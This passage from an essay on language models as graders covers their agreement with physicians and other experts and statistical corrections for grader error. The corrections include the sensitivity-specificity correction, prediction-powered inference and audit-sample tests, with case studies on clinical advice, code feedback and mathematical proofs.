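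The physicians' judgement still shapes the result, because they choose and weight the criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating medical rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent rationale. A model grader makes grading only as consistent as the rubric. If one physician gives 10 points for a warning and another gives 4 for a similar warning, GPT-4.1 will apply both weights.

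Physicians disagree even when they apply narrow criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians marked a criterion as met or not met. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This suggests that clearer test cases could reduce disagreement.

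Their analysis also weakens the argument that a model grader helps by applying a single standard. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so a single standard would remove little of it. About 82% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion alone. This share includes differences between cases, physicians' different reactions to particular cases, and inconsistency in the same physician from one occasion to the next, which the data do not separate well. A model that always gave the same verdict on the same answer would avoid that inconsistency.

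### Checking HealthBench's grader against physicians

OpenAI used the same physician judgements to test GPT-4.1 as a grader. The measure was macro-F1, which the evaluator gets by computing an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", and averaging them. For "met", the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct "met" verdicts ÷ (2 × correct "met" verdicts + false "met" verdicts + missed "met" verdicts)

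Averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and physicians compared with one another scored 0.681.

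GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports a similar result from another medical benchmark, MedHELM, where a panel of model graders had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This statistic measures how closely raters' scores match, and 1 is perfect. Both values are low, so "as good as clinicians" here means about as consistent as a group of people who often disagree.

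The physicians' judgements in HealthBench's check also cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas most criteria belong to a single conversation. Of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues graded, 85% were specific to one conversation. These may be easier to grade, because a criterion about antibiotics is more concrete than a general one about appropriate caution, but the agreement figures don't cover them. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models that HealthBench scored, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* shows, so any preference for its own answers could have raised its result.

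OpenAI has since released a harder successor, *HealthBench Professional*, built from clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write and revise the rubrics for each example over three phases, which should catch some of any one physician's idiosyncrasies. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark's 525 cases in a larger collection, reports a length-adjusted version of the score. The adjustment makes sense for this kind of rubric even if the grader isn't biased toward long answers, because a reply that mentions 20 things has more chances to meet a criterion than one that mentions five. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on this benchmark even when they have unlimited time and web access. The reliability of that claim depends partly on how the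 grader treats doctors' answers, which may be shorter and written differently.

### Why a reference answer makes grading easier

A grader without a reference answer has to work out what is correct, then decide whether the answer it is grading matches. A reference answer removes the first step. If the question is "What year did the bridge open?" and the reference is 1932, a grader with no information about the bridge can still mark 1923 wrong. This is why graders tend to do better on short factual tests than on open-ended advice, although they still make mistakes on factual tests.

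A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that a reference answer can help even a grader capable of working out the correct answer itself. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to 10 maths questions in both orders, making 20 gradings. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Some of the questions were elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it still often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. The failures fell to three when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers, then put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

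GPT-4's mathematical ability was the same in the first and last conditions, so the gain came from keeping its own solution separate from the answers it was grading. This method helps only if the grader can solve the problem. If it can't, its reference solution will be wrong, and it may mark correct answers down with more confidence. A reference written by an expert can add knowledge that the grader lacks.

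HealthBench's criteria work in a similar way. The criterion about antibiotics contains the medical fact, so GPT-4.1 only has to check whether the reply states it, perhaps in different words. A criterion such as "the advice is appropriately cautious" would require more medical judgment from the grader. How well a model grades against a rubric therefore depends a lot on how much of the answer the rubric contains.

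All of this assumes that the reference is correct and reasonably complete. Soboroff's complaint about answer keys still applies, because a grader that follows its reference too closely will penalise an answer that improves on it. Evaluators can tell the grader to accept valid alternatives, but recognising them brings back some of the difficulty that the reference removed.

### Repeatable scores can be repeatably wrong

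Supporters often present repeatability as an advantage of model graders. Dev and colleagues set their graders' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. They left out reasoning models partly because many don't allow this setting. But Zheng and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

In the RAND results, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku all had errors of 0.436 or 0.437 with metaprompting on HarmBench, worse than the old baseline. With DSPy on TwistDNA, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku all had an error of 0.188. Their statistical comparisons with the baseline were also identical, so they probably gave the same wrong scores, even though they came from two companies. An evaluator who checked these four graders only against one another might have concluded that the grading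 was excellent.

Grading more answers doesn't help with this kind of error. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model that classifies whether a source supports a statement, to check 12,175 statements in Google's AI Overviews against the pages they cited. HallOumi found support for 47.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. The researchers then judged 100 statements by hand and found that HallOumi had recognised only 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Solving the pass-rate equation for the true rate gives:

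(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, well outside the original interval. Its interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because it depends on only 100 human judgements. The original interval looked precise because it accounted for the limited number of statements but not for the grader's errors.

A supporter of model graders can reply that this example favours them. HallOumi made consistent errors in a known direction, so a few hours of human work could measure and correct them. An inconsistent human grader is harder to correct. This argument holds as long as the grader makes the same errors on every system being compared. A grader that gives extra credit for length, for instance, could rank the systems in the wrong order.

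### When the grader changes or disappears

Repeatability also depends on the same grader being available next year. Most model graders run on a company's servers, and the company can update or withdraw the model. Zheng and colleagues expected scores for single answers to shift more than pairwise preferences if the grader changed, because a new grader may use the scale differently even if it agrees about which answers are better.

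Suppose a model scores 60 under the old grader in January, and its successor scores 66 under a new grader in June. The six-point gain may come from better answers, a more generous grader or both. The same problem arises when a benchmark deliberately replaces its grader, as Artificial Analysis did when it moved GDPval-AA from one model grader to a panel.

More than a year after HealthBench's release, Agnoli and colleagues could still use GPT-4.1 with the original prompt and settings, and their agreement figure differed from OpenAI's by 0.002. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows stability for only one model over one period, and OpenAI may stop offering that model.

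An evaluator can avoid depending on the company by downloading an open-weight grader and keeping a copy, though that grader may be less accurate. Prometheus did far worse than the commercial models in RAND's tests, but Dev and colleagues blame the older Llama 2 models it was built on, so the gap may be smaller for newer open models. *ClinConsensus* pairs a commercial GPT-5.1 grader with a version of Qwen3-8B trained under physicians' supervision. If GPT-5.1 became unavailable, the evaluators would still have the Qwen grader but could no longer produce the combined score.

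Human panels change too, and usually faster. The experts who graded GDPval in 2025 may be unavailable or have different standards in 2027, and evaluators can't preserve the original panel. With a model grader, evaluators can at least save every answer and have the old and new graders score the same set before the old one goes offline. In the example above, if the new grader gives January's answers 65, only one of the six points gained comes from a better model. At RAND's prices, regrading 10,000 essay-length answers would cost about $40.

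## The case for model grading checked against a human sample

If an old grader and a new one score the same answers differently, evaluators still need human grades to tell which is closer to human judgement. The middle position on who should grade is therefore that a model grades every answer, people grade a random subset (the human audit sample), and evaluators compare the two sets of grades to correct the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the comparison, but correcting the score goes beyond that recommendation. If an audit shows that the grader scores answers four points too high, the evaluator has little reason to publish the uncorrected score.

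Supporters of this approach accept the main argument for human graders, which is that many benchmarks are meant to measure human judgement. The dispute is over how many human grades evaluators need, and statistically they need more than the low price of a model grader might suggest.

### Choosing what people grade

To be representative, an audit sample must be drawn at random, and every output that counts towards the score must have a known chance of being selected. If a benchmark compares five models, the sample needs outputs from all five, because the grader may be stricter with some than with others. The sample also needs to cover the same kinds of judgement as the benchmark. The physicians' check of HealthBench's grader did not meet this requirement, because it left out the criteria written for individual conversations.

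Outputs don't all need the same chance of being audited. Suppose a grader passes 820 of 1,000 outputs and fails 180, and the evaluator audits 100 of each. Each audited pass then represents 8.2 outputs and each audited fail represents 1.8, so any average has to use those weights. Without them, the fails would count too much, and the grader's sensitivity would look worse than it is.

The corrections below all treat the human grades as correct. If the people in the audit miss errors, the correction will move the score towards their mistakes. However, an evaluator who needs only 200 human grades can afford better graders than one who needs 5,000.

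### A test before a model replaces a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that a model should pass before researchers use it in place of human graders. The model and at least three people grade the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each output, whether that person's grade or the model's is closer to the grades of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both. The evaluator then repeats this for each of the other people.

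Suppose Ann and the model tie on 70 of 100 outputs, Ann is closer on 18 and the model is closer on 12. Ann then does at least as well as the model on 88% of outputs, and the model at least as well as Ann on 82%. The model is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the evaluator subtracts an allowance from Ann's figure. Calderon and colleagues used 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. If Ann is an expert, the model's 82% has to exceed 68%, and a t-test shows that it does (p is about 0.006). If she is a crowd worker, it has to exceed 78%, and the margin could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.23). The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests.

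A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than everyone on the panel. This may be a sensible trade-off, but passing doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert, especially since the allowance is largest for experts.

The test also rewards agreement with the human panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal grader under their test always gives the panel's majority verdict, or its average on a numerical scale. If most of the panel share a misconception, a model that shares it will do well. An evaluator could also make a model look good by recruiting weak human graders, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the people they used and report how well those people agreed with each other.

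In the original experiments, on ten data sets with models from 2024, success varied between tasks and even within them. When grading photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour-related features but did poorly on shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the test. The original requires the same people to grade every output, a condition that 11 of the paper's 20 data sets did not meet. The new version repeatedly draws a random set of outputs with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the model's grade, and measures how much the agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several graders. By default, the model passes if the swap reliably adds less than 10% to the disagreement. If alpha is 0.60 for people alone, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha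 has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a data set. The figure rose to 95 when each model used the best of five prompting methods, although picking the best of five also makes a pass by chance more likely. Passing depended most on the task, so a pass on one benchmark is weak evidence about another. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test, but the researchers advise against using it when the human graders' own alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement among them for a model to preserve.

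Even a model that passes the check against the human sample needs its scores corrected. If one person on a large panel is too lenient, the other graders dilute the effect, but if a model that replaces the whole panel is too lenient, its leniency affects every score.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often skip the correction if the model grader agrees with people often enough. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that high agreement still allows large errors in a model's score. If a grader agrees with people on 90% of outputs, its score for a model can be up to 10 points too high or too low, depending on which way its errors fall. It could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, reversing a true gap of 19 points. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, so without further assumptions, agreement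 would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee the right order.

A fairly good grader can reverse a ranking. For example, a grader with no answer key might mark 100 true-or-false questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model X gets those 80 questions right and five more, and Model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each additional correct answer differs from the grader's and is marked wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85, even though Y answered more questions correctly.

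This is an extreme form of Soboroff's objection to machine-written answer keys. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses on two-choice questions when every evaluated model correctly answers every question that the grader answers correctly. Real models don't fully meet this condition. Dorner and colleagues scored the ten best models on the knowledge test MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which had answered 79% of the questions correctly. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

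### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

An audit sample lets the evaluator estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the earlier pass-rate equation gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

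Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. A model that is right 80% of the time gets an observed rate of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 82%. One that is right 60% of the time gets 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 69%. The 20-point gap has shrunk to 13, because the grader multiplies every gap by 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65. The correction reverses this:

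- (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 80%
- (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 60%

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about quality.

The same idea works for scales with more than two levels, using a table of how often the grader gives each rating to outputs at each true level. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers and a grader that avoided extreme ratings. The grader rated about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. But a six-level scale needs a table of 36 entries, and some may depend on only a handful of audited outputs.

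### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain for three reasons: the model graded a limited number of outputs, and people checked a limited number of bad answers and a limited number of good ones. Lee and colleagues combine these in one formula for the variance, the square of the standard error. Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of outputs that only the model graded:

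variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ bad answers audited + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ good answers audited] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The specificity term has the weight (1 − t)² because specificity matters most when many answers are bad, while sensitivity matters most when many are good. The final division makes the whole estimate less certain if the grader is poor.

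Suppose the grader alone scores 2,000 outputs from the 80% model above, and an audit of 200 more finds 160 good and 40 bad. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 87%. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would have reported 82%, plus or minus 1.7 points. If the grader scored a million more outputs, the standard error would only fall to 3.1 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

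Lee and colleagues adjust this interval slightly for small samples. In their simulations with 200 audited outputs, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The interval that ignored grader errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the errors happened to cancel.

They also show that evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing the mix of good and bad answers in the audit. For the grader above, their rule gives about 70 bad answers and 130 good ones, since specificity is the less certain of the two rates. This mix would reduce the standard error only slightly, to 3.2 points. It is also hard to choose in advance, because evaluators don't know which answers are bad until people have graded them.

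If the evaluator discarded the model's grades and averaged the 200 human ones, the standard error would be 2.8 points, lower than the 3.3 points with the correction. The correction uses the human grades only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores that 80% of the audited answers were good.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the same human grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. They tested seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on answers that users of the website Chatbot Arena had compared in pairs. None was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Users' tastes differ, which may partly explain the Chatbot Arena result, and a second person might not have been accurate enough either.

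Lee and colleagues used the same data to measure how the correction affects rankings. They ranked six models in 100 random trials, using 10% of the human-labelled pairs as the audit, and counted how often the result exactly matched the ranking from human votes.

| Grader | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
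| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs in the audit | 61% | 75% |

The correction clearly helped with the first two graders. GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right order, so a correction based on a small audit mostly added noise. A correction based on a larger audit helped with GPT-4.1 too.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method, called prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the audit. It starts from an identity: the average human grade equals the average model grade plus the average difference between the two. The evaluator estimates the first part from the many outputs that the model graded and the second from the few that people graded too:

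estimate = model's average on the bulk + average of (human grade − model grade) on the audit sample

A grader that is too generous raises the first part and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so its bias cancels out. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the grader is generous.

Suppose a model grader passes 82% of 2,000 outputs. People and the model both grade another 200, drawn at random from the same source. Both pass 150 of these and both fail 30. The model alone passes 14 (7%), and people alone pass 6 (3%). The human pass rate in this sample is therefore 4 percentage points lower than the model's, so the estimated human pass rate is 82% − 4% = 78%.

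For the standard error, each audited output has a difference of −1, 0 or +1. The differences are nonzero for 10% of outputs and average −0.04, so their variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The variance of the model's pass-or-fail grades is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. Dividing each by its sample size and adding gives:

standard error = √(0.0984 ÷ 200 + 0.1476 ÷ 2,000) = 2.4 points

The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) = 2.9 points. Reaching 2.4 points with only human grades would take about 300 of them, so the model's 2,000 grades reduced the error as much as about 100 more human grades would have.

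If the grader is poor, the differences between its grades and the human grades can vary more than the human grades themselves, which makes the prediction-powered estimate less precise than the plain human average. The evaluator can fix this by taking a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the human average when the grader is poor. In theory, with the best weights, using the model's grades can't make the estimate less precise, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate the weights from the audit. In the example, the best weight on the prediction-powered estimate is about two-thirds.

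| Method, with 200 audited outputs | Standard error | Worth this many human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 2.9 points | 200 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 3.3 points | about 155 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 points | about 300 |
| The same, with the best weights | 2.2 points | about 355 |
| Best weights and unlimited model grades | 2.1 points | about 385 |

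### Reusing an audit for another model

Despite its results in the table, the first correction has an advantage when the audit comes from a different set of outputs. Suppose evaluators audit a model in January that is right 60% of the time. The grader, with the same sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 as before, passes 69% of its outputs, so the average difference is −9 points. In June they test a better model, and the grader passes 82%. If they reuse January's difference, prediction-powered inference gives 73%, while the correction for error rates gives the right answer of 80%.

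The average difference changed because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers, and June's model gives fewer bad answers for the grader to pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the correction for error rates stayed accurate when the share of good answers changed between the audit and the test, but prediction-powered inference became biased.

To compare 20 models, evaluators need 4,000 human grades if they audit 200 outputs from each model, but only 200 if they reuse a single audit for all of them. Reusing the audit works only if the model grader has the same error rates for every model.

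If error rates differ between recognisable groups, such as short and long answers, evaluators can estimate and correct for them separately in each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate and includes a version for graders whose accuracy varies across outputs. But each additional group needs its own human grades, which reduces the saving. A fresh audit of each model is safer when evaluators can afford it.

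### The limit on savings

The last row of the table shows that even with unlimited model grades, the 200 human grades would have been worth fewer than 400. With the best weights, each human grade would then be worth 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) human grades used alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and model grades. In the example, ρ² is 0.48, which gives 1.93. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail grades and a random audit, no unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the grades depend on the particular question.

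They then prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, ρ² is at most one half, so the grader can save at most half of the human grades. "No more accurate" here means that the grader agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on a share no larger than the evaluated model's true score.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a grader makes 10 mistakes when marking the answers. If the grader's only mistakes are passing wrong answers, it passes everything, like Grader A, and saves no human grades. If it passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones, like Grader B, ρ² is 0.20 and each human grade is worth as much as 1.25 without the grader. In the best case, it catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones, so half the answers it fails are right. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, and each human grade is worth 1.8. The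 grader agrees with people 90% of the time in all three cases, so agreement alone doesn't show how much labour it can save.

The limit matters most for new frontier models, which may be better than any available grader. The limit's main assumption is that grading a task is about as hard as doing it. A good reference answer or a detailed rubric, as in HealthBench, can make grading much easier, which raises the limit. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit is four instead of two. Older and cheaper models are also easier to grade well, and many applications use them.

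Experiments suggest that the saving is often smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader and experts as the standard, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues also replaced the grader's yes-or-no verdicts with the probability that its next-word predictions gave to the evaluated model's answer. This helped somewhat, and pushed the factor slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B graded a model about 5% less accurate than itself. These graders are now old. Newer graders should do better on easy tasks, but the models that evaluators most want to test have also improved.

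RAND's model grader cost less than 1/1,500 as much per essay as a person, but an evaluator who wants a corrected score of a given precision can't cut the human budget by anything like that factor. Halving that budget would still free about 1,000 hours of expert time per model evaluated on GDPval. The model grader's scores on the bulk of the outputs can also help evaluators find which topics need closer human attention, though a score for a single topic needs audited outputs from that topic.

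### Estimating particular biases with Skewed Score

These corrections repair the total without explaining what was wrong with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, promotes a method that tries to identify the causes. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses regression to predict each grade from facts about the grader and about the output. A simple version might be:

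grade = baseline + effect of the evaluated model + effect of the grader + effect of length + extra effect of length if the grader is a model + bonus if the grader wrote the answer

Suppose that, on a 10-point scale, people score an answer 0.5 points higher for every extra 100 words, and a model grader scores it 0.8 points higher. The extra 0.3 points is the model's length bias relative to people. People may have good reason to prefer longer answers, which could be more complete. The bonus in the last term estimates the grader's preference for its own answers. This estimate only makes sense if people graded the same or similar answers, because the grader's own answers might be better.

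Because the regression is Bayesian, it returns a range of plausible values for each effect, for example an extra length effect between 0.1 and 0.5. It can also estimate how strict each grader is and how each item differs from the rest. If someone graded only six outputs, a hierarchical version of the regression pulls the estimate of their strictness towards the group average, since six grades are weak evidence that a grader is unusually strict or lenient. *Skewed Score* applies the same approach to pairwise preferences and to agreement between graders. For agreement, it gives a range instead of a single kappa and helps show which differences between graders or items caused the disagreement.

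The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to run the analysis but provide no evidence about how biased real graders are. The regression can also estimate only the effects the researcher includes. If a model grader gives extra marks for confident wording and nobody has recorded how confident each answer sounds, the regression may attribute those marks to length or to the evaluated model. Prediction-powered inference would remove their effect from the total without identifying the cause.

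## How closely model graders match human experts

Correcting for grader error requires measuring it, and studies from 2025 and 2026 found errors of very different sizes. The literature review in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that, in subjective domains, well-prompted model graders agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. HealthBench's check against physicians and RAND's pilot with nonexperts are consistent with that. Other researchers found graders that missed most bad outputs, or that matched doctors on one criterion and were useless on another. Whether a model can stand in for an expert seems to depend on the task, the criterion and the kind of error the evaluator most wants to avoid.

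### Clinical advice in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared doctors and models as graders of medical advice. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions of the kind they might ask a clinician, and five language models and some local clinicians answered them. Six other doctors, from a district hospital, graded 524 question-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. (The paper also mentions about 3,000 responses, probably because each question had six answers.) They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than a point.

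Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedGemma and GPT-OSS graded the answers with the same criteria and four examples of human scores. Williams and colleagues called a model equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two (the paper's discussion says one), Gemini on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too generous on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

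Combining the models helped only a little. The best weighted panel matched the doctors on only five criteria, even though the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these doctors' scores. A panel that weighted all five models equally matched them on one.

Equivalence here refers to average scores, and a model can get the average right while grading individual answers badly. The average kappa was 0.22 between a model and a doctor, compared with 0.32 between two doctors. Neither figure is high, and the doctors had an advantage because they had discussed their larger disagreements.

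One criterion asked how well an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or social status. All five models gave virtually every answer a perfect score, while the doctors found some answers biased. A health ministry that relied on the models' scores would learn almost nothing about demographic bias. The doctors may have read the criterion more broadly than the researchers intended, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard of correctness. General ignorance of Rwanda probably doesn't explain the models' scores, because they didn't fail in this way on the related criterion about local context.

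The doctors received about $9.17 per response. Claude, the most expensive model, cost about 12 cents per response in Kinyarwanda, or 75 times less. An evaluator could let Claude grade the four criteria on which it matched the doctors and pay doctors to grade the other seven. The saving would be modest, though, because a doctor has to read the whole answer to score even one criterion.

Some models' scores were also further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda, by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, although GPT-OSS's were closer. Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt without Rwandan clinical guidelines and expect that a more detailed one might narrow the gaps. Their criteria were also much more general than HealthBench's, which may explain why GPT-4.1 graded so well on HealthBench.

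### Graders that accept wrong answers

An average score also can't show whether a generous grader overrates everything slightly or fails to notice bad work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured these errors separately. They had 14 language models write feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. The researchers also had human experts' labels for the feedback from six of the models. Labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

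Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this tendency to accept both right and wrong outputs "agreeableness". Raw agreement hides this tendency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would still agree with the experts on 91% of the feedback.

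Agreeableness also hides differences between the evaluated models. The experts judged 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. By the pass-rate equation, the same grader would pass 95.0% of Claude's feedback and 93.2% of GPT-4's, so the gap would shrink from about nine points to about two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its raw agreement would be about 82%. An evaluator who chose by raw agreement would pick the agreeable grader over Gemini, even though Gemini's verdicts contain more information. Gemini would preserve 37% of any true gap between two models, compared with 21% for the agreeable grader.

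A majority vote of the 14 graders helped little, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four graders rejected raised this to 30.9%. Under this rule, the estimate of each model's accuracy was within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figure. The estimates were close mainly because the valid feedback the rule rejected nearly offset the invalid feedback it accepted, which could still mislead students.

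Calibration on human labels gave the best estimates. Jain and colleagues fitted the pass-rate equation to all 196 combinations of feedback writer and grader at once, using the experts' labels to constrain the graders' error rates. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, the method did about as well as the four-vote rule, and with labels for five models its error was 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues call this last figure a maximum, but using labels for five models leaves only one to test on, so the figure appears to be an average over six such tests. Like the earlier correction, the method assumes equal error rates for every model, and the evidence for it comes from only one task.

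### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are a hard test for a lenient grader because a proof can look professional throughout and still fail because of one unjustified step. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

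The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table applies the paper's pass and error rates to 1,000 proofs, of which the experts would pass 677 and fail 323.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because it failed more good proofs than any other grader. GPT-5.2 Pro was the most reliable of the seven overall, but it still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. It had drafted the rubrics, which experts then revised, and this may have helped it.

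Several graders were much too generous in particular fields. Claude Opus 4.5 graded an average of 0.18 above the experts in its most generous field, compared with 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen and Llama, that field was combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object and show that it works. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh in complex analysis, by 0.14 and 0.15 respectively. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept routine steps without a full derivation, while the models penalised the omission. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore improve grades in combinatorics but worsen them in complex analysis.

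Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its grades and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that better instructions have limited value. This doesn't follow, because the experts had graded with the ordinary rubric, so a model that followed the stricter one should have moved away from their grades.

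Awarding partial credit is harder still. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested models on 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers had inserted errors into correct proofs, and two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a five-point difference much more than a one-point difference. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. These figures are rough because the sample is small. The inserted errors were also subtle, and may be harder to find than the ones models usually make.

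How evaluators use a model can matter about as much as which model they use. Ospanov and colleagues propose a method in which the model writes a case for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly scores how fair those cases are and chooses the best. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. *RefGrader* (2025) also reports that grading in several steps gave partial credit closer to the human grades than grading in one step.

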